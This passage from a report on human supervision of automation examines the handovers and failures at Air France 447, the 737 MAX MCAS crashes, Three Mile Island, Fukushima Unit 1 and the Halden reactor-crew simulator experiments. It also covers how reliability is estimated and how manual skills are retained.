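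An attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks before the car did, and at Level 2 watching for them was the driver's job. The car's automatic emergency braking did not help, because Xiaomi had not designed it to react to obstacles such as barriers and cones.

China's industry ministry called in nearly 60 carmakers and suppliers in April 2025 and told them to stop exaggerating what their systems could do, explain the limits clearly, and test new driving software properly before sending it to customers' cars. In September Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update. The market regulator said the cars' highway driving-assistance system might fail to recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. That month the industry ministry also published a draft compulsory standard, intended to apply from 2027, that would require cars with Level 2 systems to monitor drivers' hands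 and eyes.

Monitoring would make a driver more likely to be looking when the barriers come into view, but it would not lengthen a two-second warning. The car has to detect roadworks sooner or drive more slowly at night to give a longer warning, and the recall addresses only earlier detection.

China is still pursuing Level 3 automation. In December 2025 the ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, one for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for expressways at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. A car going 80 km/h travels about 280 metres if it gives ten seconds of warning and then brakes gently to a stop.

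## How pilots respond when automation fails or hands back control

An airliner crew at cruising altitude usually has far more time to respond when automation hands back control than a driver approaching roadworks. But on 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 never worked out what was wrong in the 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the aircraft hitting the Atlantic.

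### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. At about 2:02 UTC the captain left to rest, and the less experienced of the two remaining co-pilots was flying. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, in cloud, and too heavy to climb much higher in air that was warmer than forecast.

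An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the A330's three probes, and the speed readings dropped sharply. The autopilot and the autothrust, which controls the engines, need those readings, so they disconnected.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying took over and pulled the nose up |
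| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounded for about three seconds |
| 2:10:16 | The other pilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display recovered and showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and went on pulling |
| About 2:11:06 | All the displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots |
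| About 2:11:42 | The captain came back. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stopped |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ended |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. On this flight, the pilot's first pull sent the aircraft climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which slowed it down. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to go down. He lowered the nose slightly, but not enough to stop climbing. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell with its nose still up. The wing was meeting the air at about 6 degrees when the continuous stall warning started, and at more than 40 degrees by the time the captain returned.

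The crew had roughly two minutes to recover the aircraft, not the full four, though pushing the stick forward takes far less time than that. The aircraft left its safe range of flight within a minute, and the BEA thought that by about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered it.

### Why nobody recognised the stall

Both pilots were startled when the autopilot disconnected, and the BEA thought any crew would have been. Startle may explain the first sharp pull on the stick, but not why the pilot kept pulling.

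The flight computers' specific check for blocked probes had worked, but the crew's screens showed only a list of consequences. The messages showed that the autothrust and some protections had been lost, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. None indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. The procedure for unreliable speeds was to disconnect the automatics and fly at a known nose angle and thrust, but neither pilot called for it. They had practised it a few months earlier, in an exercise that produced no such string of messages.

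The change of control mode added to the difficulty. An Airbus's computers usually translate stick movements into movements of the control surfaces under rules called "normal law", which include envelope protection to prevent a stall. When the computers rejected the speed readings, they switched to "alternate law", which on this flight had no stall protection. The aircraft also responded more directly in roll, and the pilot flying was soon busy correcting side-to-side rolling that his own large inputs prolonged.

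In pitch, though, the aircraft behaved much as before. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as speed falls, and can feel through the controls that a stall is approaching. The A330 in alternate law doesn't give that cue. As the pilot kept pulling, the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

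The other pilot read out the change to alternate law. The BEA suggests the pilot flying may not have taken in what it meant, and may have kept to a common belief that the aircraft couldn't stall. He may also have feared flying too fast. Theory courses taught pilots that buffet, the shaking that comes before a stall, can also be a sign of excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. About 50 seconds into the continuous stall warning, he said he had the impression that they had speed, and pulled the thrust back to idle. These explanations are plausible, but they remain guesses because he never told anyone what he was trying to do.

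The A330 was now so deep in the stall that its measured speed fell below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid, and without valid angles the stall warning stops. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by mistakenly pulling back again, and the warning stopped.

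This is a serious design flaw, but it took effect too late to have caused the accident. The stall warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it. An alarm for leaving their assigned altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it began, so they may not have picked out the new sound. The intermittent warning probably hindered the captain most, because he walked in just as it stopped and had to diagnose a stall he had not seen begin.

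The BEA's review of earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in the cruise suggests that the three pilots were not unusually poor. None of the earlier crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for that failure, and almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. The earlier crews survived because they stayed close to their flight path.

### The 737 MAX crashes

Nine years later, Boeing's 737 MAX confronted pilots with automation that would not let go. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles to the air they tend to push the nose up further. Boeing countered this with MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which turns the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

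1. MCAS became active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. If the sensor it was using showed too steep an angle between the wing and the air, it moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about 10 seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels.
4. If the angle still read too high 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

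The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Pulling back on the column stopped a stabiliser from running nose-down on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off from Bali in a MAX whose left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall, and the speeds and altitudes on his side disagreed with those on the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. After this had happened several times, the captain turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. He turned it back on, the trouble returned almost at once, and he turned it off again and left it off. The crew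 then flew to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help, and they found the right response without knowing that MCAS existed. But they reported the fault incompletely, so the sensor problem went uncorrected, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. They had saved their own flight, but the next crew flew with the same defect, much as a quick manual trip at Salem had hidden the broken breakers.

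That crew flew Lion Air flight 610 the following morning. They countered MCAS with the trim switches, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, though they had no way of knowing that. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered it each time until the last few, when they did not trim back far enough. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

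Nine days later, in an emergency directive, the FAA described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

On 10 March 2019 the left angle sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser for 9 seconds. The captain partly corrected it, MCAS acted again, and he countered that movement too. The crew then used the cutout switches about half a minute after MCAS first acted. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. It was also flying so fast, with the engines near take-off power, that the air pressure on the tail made the hand wheel extremely difficult to turn.

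According to the recorder, the electric trim was working again about 32 seconds before impact. There were two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. All 157 people aboard died.

Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in the crash. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian final report gives only MCAS as the probable cause. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) says both agencies thought the report had neglected the crew's performance. Both positions have some merit, because MCAS created the emergency and the speed the crew allowed to build up made it much harder to escape.

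### The four-second assumption

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating wrongly in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the controls and follow a memorised procedure. FAA guidance allowed one second to recognise such a problem and three more to react, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*. A joint review by several countries' regulators found no studies to support those figures.

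MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and 2.4 degrees in nine. The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times the four seconds that the guidance allowed. He may well have pulled on the column sooner, but pulling does not undo the trim.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to deal with an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", so Boeing already had a warning that four seconds might not be enough. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX includes a section on this episode.

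AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports the committee chairman's account of the FAA's analysis after the Lion Air crash. The agency assumed that 99 crews in 100 could follow the new directive and react within 10 seconds. It still projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life if nobody corrected the fault, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian crew, who crashed, are the only one known to have faced the fault after the directive. One case is too few to measure a failure rate, but a crash in the first known case would have been unlikely if the true rate were 1 in 100.

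The NTSB's main criticism was that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced only the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause. In the real aircraft, the false angle-of-attack reading that triggered MCAS also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The crews therefore had several procedures to choose from before they noticed the trim. The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

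Those tests also used test pilots, according to Air101 (2019), which carried a Reuters report on the NTSB's findings. A test pilot in a simulator knows that something is about to fail. The four-second figure therefore rested on a simplified fault and unrepresentative pilots, both of which probably made responses look faster than they would be on an ordinary flight.

### What changed afterwards

The FAA (2021) listed the faults that Boeing had to correct, including the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The new software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the column. Pilots also have to practise handling the failure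 in a simulator. The FAA allowed the MAX back into service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

Most of this reduces the need for pilots to respond quickly, rather than helping them respond faster. The FAA and Boeing did not respond to the two crashes by raising the assumed pilot response time from four seconds to eight.

The certification rules have changed more slowly. In December 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of what the FAA and manufacturers assume about pilots, including how much time they need when several alerts conflict. Yet GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), written by a manufacturers' working group, found still no guidance on how to check such assumptions in a hazard assessment. It called for manufacturers to document each assumption and test it on representative pilots, in tests that include the failure's other effects. EASA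 had published a memo in 2022 on human factors in these assessments. The FAA revised its own rule on system safety assessments in August 2024, but mainly to deal with hidden equipment failures.

Congress also required new airliner designs to have better alerting systems. It later exempted two more versions of the MAX on condition that Boeing added a calculated third value for the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and speed warnings. Being able to silence the warnings might have helped all three crews, since the control column shook throughout each flight.

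### Mode confusion and automation surprise

An automation surprise, as Barshi describes it, occurs when automation behaves in a way its supervisor did not expect. One common cause is mode confusion, in which the person believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, and so gives it the wrong command or misreads what it is doing.

Air France 447 probably involved at least two mode confusions. If the pilot flying thought he was still in normal law, the control mode in which the computers prevent a stall, a stall warning would have seemed impossible. He may also have been misled by the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished when the speeds failed, then came back in a different mode, set to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The pilot may have followed them, believing they would hold his cruising height. The flight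 mode annunciator showed the new mode, but nobody read it out.

The Lion Air crews flying the 737 MAX didn't know MCAS existed, so they were surprised by it rather than confused about its modes. Extending the flaps turned MCAS off and retracting them turned it on, but the crews had no reason to connect the flaps with what the plane was doing. The Ethiopian pilots did have the FAA's directive, which described what a false angle-of-attack reading would do.

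Barshi borrows the phrase "strong, silent, and wrong", which the researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods use to describe some automation. MCAS fits this description. It had enough control over the tail to overpower the pilots, it was acting on a false reading, and none of the many cockpit alarms indicated that it was active. The Airbus's automation, by contrast, correctly detected that its data were bad and gave up control, but it gave the pilots almost no indication of why. The Air France pilots had full control of a sound aircraft but did not understand what it was doing, whereas the MAX pilots understood that the nose was going down but had to fight the automation to raise it.

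### Whether a better handover would have helped

A clearer handover would quite possibly have saved Air France 447. The computers had already identified the problem, so Airbus could have programmed them to display a message such as "speeds unreliable, hold pitch and thrust". The BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning like this. According to the NTSB, the BEA had closed the recommendation by 2019 and rated EASA's response only "partially adequate". The message would have appeared in the first seconds, before the pilots had formed a wrong idea of the situation, though it might still have failed, since they ignored a synthetic voice calling out "stall".

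A slower handover might have worked even better. The right-side speed display, the last to recover, was wrong for at most 61 seconds. The aircraft could still measure its nose angle accurately, and in alternate law it would have stayed nearly level with no stick input except some correction in roll. The thrust was a little too low for level flight. An autopilot that could raise it to a suitable level and hold the nose and wings steady for one minute would have returned a flyable aircraft with working speed displays. Boeing's 787 has a feature that partly addresses this problem, since it can estimate its speed from other data if the probes fail.

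Slowing the handover would not have helped on the MAX, because the pilots were already flying by hand. A better explanation of the system would probably have given the crew of Lion Air 610 a good chance, since the previous crew had coped once they thought of the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew had that explanation and used the switches, but that wasn't enough. They needed a system that stopped after its first wrong activation or moved the tail less.

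### What each view takes from the crashes

Only one of the three crews who met a false MCAS activation kept control, although regulators had certified the aircraft on the assumption that practically all would. People who hold the safeguard view can point to that crew, who landed their Lion Air flight safely, and to the earlier crews who lost their speed readings and survived. They can also argue that nobody supported the crews who died. Boeing hid MCAS from its pilots, and Airbus gave its pilots a stall warning that stopped during a stall. Those failures are good reasons to improve displays and training, including training for surprise.

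These crashes support the nominal-supervision view less than they may seem to, because lapses of attention don't explain any of them. Two minutes before the failure, the Air France co-pilots had adjusted the weather radar and turned to avoid a storm. The MAX crews were actively flying from the start. Bainbridge's point about the mental picture fits much better, because each crew had to diagnose a complicated machine when its indications made least sense.

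MCAS is close to an ideal case for the no-reliance view. Pilots rarely need it, so it should switch itself off when its sensors disagree, and it now does. The failure on Air France 447 is harder to fix this way. The A330 had three speed probes so that its computers could reject a faulty reading, but ice blocked the probes at the same time. The crew or the automation still had to fly the aircraft, so the choice was between a better automatic fallback and a better-prepared crew.

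The MAX is most awkward for people who favour active control, because its pilots were flying and the machine was there to correct them, as this view recommends. In the Delft simulator, drivers crashed because the backup did not release the controls quickly enough. MCAS did release them when a pilot used the trim switches, but only for five seconds.

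## How reactor crews respond when minutes count

The crew at Three Mile Island in 1979 had well over an hour to save their reactor's core, much longer than the 737 MAX pilots had. They failed because they misunderstood what was happening, and for a long time nothing corrected them.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps feeding water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, the valve should have closed about 10 seconds later, but it stayed open.

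| Time after the pumps stopped | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | The reactor tripped, and the relief valve opened and stuck |
| About 2 minutes | Emergency cooling pumps started automatically |
| About 4½ minutes | The operators shut off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other |
| 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes | They switched off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating |
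| 2 hours 22 minutes | They closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak |

The control panel had a light for the relief valve, but it showed only whether the valve's electromagnet had power. When the control system cut the power to close the valve, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

Elish says the operators had to infer the water level, meaning the level in the reactor vessel. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. The operators judged the level from the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure with a cushion of steam. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the plant was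 losing water.

The operators' training made the mistake more likely, because it had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely. Without its steam cushion, they would struggle to control the pressure. When the emergency pumps started and the water level kept rising, they cut the flow. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that listed them at times ran more than two hours behind.

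### Why two hours were not enough

The operators had clues that the reactor was losing water. The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so they expected that. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* describes the escaping water running into a tank in the basement of the reactor building, but the gauges for that tank were behind the main panels. The coolant pumps shook because steam had mixed with the water, and the operators switched them off to prevent damage. All of this made sense to the operators because they thought the system had too much water.

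Extra time helps a crew only if something makes them doubt their explanation. At Three Mile Island, that doubt seems to have come from a shift supervisor who had just arrived and had not spent two hours explaining the readings away. The supervisor had the backup valve closed at 6:22, but the crew took nearly another hour to turn the emergency pumps back up, because stopping the leak did not show them how much water had been lost. The operators at Salem in 1983 needed only 25 seconds because they could see at once what was wrong.

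*Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* (2024), a paper on nuclear automation, repeats the common view that the plant would have recovered on its own if the operators had left the pumps alone. This is probably right, but the same crew could also have ended the accident in its first minutes by closing the backup valve, if the light had shown the relief valve's real position. The accident is strong evidence against letting people intervene on bad information, but less so against letting them intervene at all.

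### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident, plants wrote most of their emergency procedures for particular accidents. The crew had to diagnose the problem, such as a leaking reactor pipe or a broken steam line, before opening the matching procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong procedure. In the 1980s the industry moved to symptom-based procedures, which a crew can start without knowing what has gone wrong.

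At plants that follow the guidelines of the Westinghouse owners' group, crews open the same procedure, E-0, after every reactor trip. They check that the safety systems are running, then compare readings with a list of conditions. If the readings match a condition, the crew move to a more specific procedure, such as E-3 for a broken steam-generator tube. Meanwhile, the shift supervisor monitors a few critical safety functions, such as heat removal through the steam generators. If one fails, the crew turn to a procedure for restoring it, whatever the cause.

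E-0 also sets conditions for shutting off emergency cooling, and the crew should leave it on if the pressure is falling. The pressure was falling when the operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow, so following this rule would probably have saved the core.

The NRC also required plants to show the relief valve's actual position and how close the cooling water was to boiling. The operators had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the accident they faced. American crews now practise on full-scope simulators, which copy a plant's whole control room and respond as the plant would. The NRC lists new training and staffing rules and better instruments among the main changes.

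### The Halden experiments

These reforms help most when the instruments are right. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* summarises experiments at Halden in Norway that tested what happens when the readings are misleading. (HRA is human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task.) Fourteen licensed crews from one plant worked in a full-scope simulator. Each had a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assistant, but not the turbine operator they would have had at their own plant. They trained on the simulator for about eight hours beforehand and did not know which accidents to expect.

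In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes in the steam generators and boils separate water around them. If a tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam system and may escape into the air. The crew have to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it.

Every crew faced this accident twice. In the plain version, radiation alarms sounded almost at once. In the misleading version, a steam line broke at nearly the same time. Valves closed automatically in response, so radioactive steam no longer reached the detectors on the steam lines, and the researchers disabled the other radiation readings. The NRC's report on the pilot phase gives the crews' times:

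| | Plain version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Fastest and slowest crew | 10 and 21 minutes | 20 and 45 minutes |
| Median | 15 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| Crews within the limit | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Average time from starting E-0 to opening E-3 | 7 minutes | Almost 21 minutes |
| Average time to isolate the steam generator | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

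Crews spent nearly all the extra time working out what was wrong. At step 19 of E-0, crews check for radiation in the steam system. In the plain version, all 14 crews found it and moved to E-3. In the misleading version, the detectors showed none, and few if any crews considered that the closed valves might be keeping radiation from reaching them. Most eventually recognised the broken tube from the rising water level in one steam generator. Only five found a step in the procedures that directed them to E-3 or confirmed their decision. The slowest crew started the procedure for ending emergency cooling and had to come back.

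A symptom-based procedure therefore spares the crew from diagnosing the fault only while the symptom is visible. When the symptom wasn't visible, these crews relied on their knowledge of the plant, which is why people are needed according to the safeguard view. They were slow, but all 14 eventually isolated the right steam generator. The time limits came largely from what trainers expected of a competent crew, and missing them would not by itself have damaged the core.

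A later part of the exercise closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. The crews opened a relief valve to lower the pressure and then tried to close it, but the researchers kept it about 6 per cent open. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve as open, and all seven ordered the backup valve closed within the five-minute limit. The other seven had an indicator that falsely showed it as closed, and none of them did so in time. Five minutes is a harsh limit, because clearer signs of the leak appeared only later. The result shows how heavily crews rely on such an indicator, but not that they would have missed the leak for two hours.

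### When extra time did help

In another test, the steam generators lost their water supply. The remedy is "bleed and feed", in which the crew open relief valves on the reactor and pump in cold water to carry the heat away. They should start when the level in two of the three steam generators falls below 12 per cent. With working gauges, all 10 crews with usable results started in time. In the harder version, two gauges stuck above 12 per cent while the steam generators emptied, and seven of the 10 crews failed to start before the steam generators ran dry.

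The three successes were not very reassuring either, because two of those crews had let the reactor's pressure rise through their own actions, and high pressure happened to be the other signal for starting. In one of the crews that failed, operators suspected the gauges, but their supervisor disagreed.

All seven late crews then started bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators had dried out, within the 25 minutes that the researchers allowed for preventing core damage. The extra time helped them because the stuck gauges now drew flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to recognise. For some crews, a pump they had been struggling to use also stopped, which removed a competing task.

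*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) adds results from a smaller American study with four crews. In one scenario, a pump appeared to be delivering full flow to the steam generators, but a valve in the wrong position was diverting the water. All four crews recognized the problem and started bleed and feed within the 45 minutes allowed. In another scenario, the reactor's coolant pumps lost the water that cools their seals while a failed electrical panel set off a stream of alarms. The crews had to stop the pumps and start a backup supply before the seals overheated, and all four failed.

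The two studies also showed how crews misuse procedures. Some skipped or misread steps, or judged a trend too early and moved on before it reversed. Some understood what the plant needed but still waited for conditions to get bad enough to literally meet a written criterion. Liao and colleagues think following the text word for word may be a way of coping with stress, because it takes less thought.

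The failure rates come from a few crews in unusually difficult scenarios, so they do not describe ordinary emergencies. The comparison between versions is much stronger because the same people did both.

### Turning minutes into a probability

Engineers need a failure rate for the crew in order to calculate a plant's overall risk. Many methods of human reliability analysis start with the time budget. The analyst subtracts the time needed to carry out the action, which leaves a time T for diagnosis. If crews' diagnosis times follow a log-normal curve with median m and spread σ, the chance that a crew takes too long is

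P = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The analyst then adds an allowance for slips in carrying out the action.

In the plain version of the Halden scenario, crews had 20 minutes and needed about 5 to isolate the steam generator, which left 15 for diagnosis. The typical crew took about 10 minutes to diagnose the problem. With an assumed spread of 0.3, the formula gives about a 9 per cent chance of taking too long, and one crew in 14 did. In the misleading version, crews had about 19 minutes for diagnosis but typically needed 20. The formula gives a 57 per cent chance of taking too long, and half the crews failed.

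The formula does well here because it uses diagnosis times that the researchers measured afterwards. An analyst who assumed in advance that the misleading version would also take 10 minutes to diagnose would have predicted a failure rate below 2 per cent. Estimating how long people will take to understand a confusing situation is the hard part, and the formula doesn't help with it.

The curve also assumes that more time always helps. The operators at Three Mile Island had roughly 100 minutes before the core began to uncover. With a typical diagnosis time of 20 minutes and the same spread, the formula predicts a failure rate below one in ten million. Analysts avoid such implausibly low rates by setting a minimum, which they choose by judgement.

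Other methods start from a basic error rate and multiply it to account for conditions such as stress, poor training or unclear displays. The analyst has to decide which conditions apply and how strongly. Most methods also assume a typical crew, although the Halden crews took very different routes through the same procedures.

### How well the analysts predicted

Thirteen teams of analysts from regulators, industry and research institutes produced 14 sets of predictions for the Halden crews without seeing the results. They were fairly good at recognising which tasks would be hardest, but many underestimated the failure rates for those tasks, even allowing for the small number of crews. Some identified the right difficulties in their written analysis but did not account for them in their estimates.

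The teams also disagreed widely. Their estimates for a single tube-rupture task typically differed by a factor of 30 to 100, even after Liao and colleagues left out the highest and lowest. For the tasks after the loss of water supply, the factor was about 10, though the analysts had seen the first set of results by then, which may have helped.

No method was consistently cautious, so the NRC warns against assuming that any of them gives a safe upper limit. The analysts were too pessimistic about recovery. All seven crews that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed met the next one, though most analysts had assumed that missing the first would make a crew more likely to miss the next.

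The experiments are better at exposing predicted failure rates that are much too low than at checking small ones. If 14 crews all succeed, the true failure rate is probably below about one in five, but it could be one in 100 or one in 10,000, and a plant's risk calculation may depend heavily on which it is. Nobody can run enough crews through a simulator to measure such low rates directly, so analysts will keep relying on judgement to estimate how often rare failures happen.

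### Screens and computerised procedures

The Halden crews already worked at screens, and the results suggest that better displays solve only part of the problem. When the level gauges stuck, three of the late crews read the current values without calling up the trend, which would have shown the levels suddenly flattening. Two others had the trend on screen but were too absorbed in their procedure to react to it.

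A computerised procedure can track which step the crew is on, fetch the readings for each step and check whether they meet the condition. This should reduce skipped steps and forgotten warnings. It would not have helped with the misleading tube rupture, because software checking for radiation at step 19 would have found none either. It would have moved on faster than the crew did, unless a programmer had foreseen that closed valves could keep radiation from the detectors.

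There is still little evidence from real control rooms. *Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* attributes the slow spread of these systems partly to regulation and partly to the cost of installing them in existing plants without a proven, quantified safety benefit. But labour costs are a reason to automate, and O'Hara and Higgins cite an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a plant's operating and maintenance costs.

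The level of automation also seems to matter. Lackman and Söderlund describe a 2010 experiment in which 20 engineering students ran a simulated nuclear control room. Automation reduced their mental workload, but they understood the situation best when they had to take part in the decisions. Students are a poor substitute for licensed operators, but the result supports having software gather and compare readings while the crew decides what to do.

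The 2024 paper proposes automating the regular tests that operators run to check that safety equipment works. These tests take a lot of time, and operators often copy down values already on a screen, which software would do more reliably. But the tests also give operators regular practice with equipment they may need in an emergency, so a plant that automates them should probably provide that practice another way.

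### Fukushima Unit 1

A control room can also lose all its displays. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake tripped the operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and Unit 1's isolation condenser started automatically. This passive cooling system condenses steam from the reactor in a tank of water. It cooled the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, so the operators closed its valves, then opened and closed them as needed. The condenser happened to be off when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, less than an hour after the earthquake.

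The flood cut off battery power as well as the main supply, so the operators could no longer see the valve positions or the water level. The loss of power probably also triggered a circuit designed to close the condenser's valves if a pipe breaks. When a few indicator lights came back that evening, the operators opened two valves, saw a little steam, and soon closed one again because they feared the condenser had run out of water. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, nobody on the shift had ever run the condenser in a real emergency.

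The 2024 paper argues that passive, fully automatic systems would have greatly changed the outcome at Fukushima. That may be true of the plant as a whole, but Unit 1's condenser was passive and had started by itself. The operators stopped it for a legitimate reason, and automatic isolation then probably made it harder to restart. Even a design that never needs a fast human response has to show people whether it is working.

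By later estimates, the water in Unit 1 fell to the top of the fuel about two and a half hours after the flood. For much of the evening, managers in the site's emergency centre believed the condenser was still cooling the reactor, so they worried more about Unit 2.

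## Whether the ability to take over survives disuse

The operators at Fukushima had to judge whether a cooling system was working, though none of them had ever run it in a real emergency. People who supervise reliable automation often get little practice at the work they may have to take over, and Bainbridge expected their skill to fade. But taking over an aircraft or a reactor requires two kinds of skill. Hand skills are reading the instruments and moving the controls accurately. Cognitive skills include keeping track of where the aircraft is, remembering what comes next, and recognising that an instrument is wrong.

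In an experiment published in 1971, researchers taught pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Their hand skills held up surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) write in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that American rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly in good weather without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

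### A 747 with the automation withdrawn

Airline pilots fly regularly, but they spend most of that time supervising automation. To see how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away instead of landing. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

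The pilots flew by hand, first with the flight director and then without it. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised without it at work, but they mostly flew well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot, and more than 10 knots from their assigned speed in 15 per cent, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot. With so few pilots, those differences could be due to chance.

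The pilots flew worst by hand during the missed approach, when they had the flight director and automatic thrust. They missed their target speed in 12 of 32 cases with both aids and in 2 of 32 with neither. Since the same pilots did better without the aids, the problem was probably the mixture of manual and automatic control rather than a loss of flying skill.

Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All had learned to do this, but none had kept it up. Fifteen could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point where the missed approach should begin, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum height. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot finished without any of these errors. The others could still work the equipment,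 but they lost track of the next step, which the computer normally keeps track of.

The researchers also caused three instrument failures, with the automatic warnings secretly switched off:

| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Who checked other instruments | Who diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
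| One heading indicator was skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All speed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The speed failure resembled the one on Air France 447, and these pilots handled it better than that crew did, since 14 of them lowered the nose at the first stall warning. But half of them set off the warning at least four times before they sorted out the problem, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may train pilots on only a few familiar failures.

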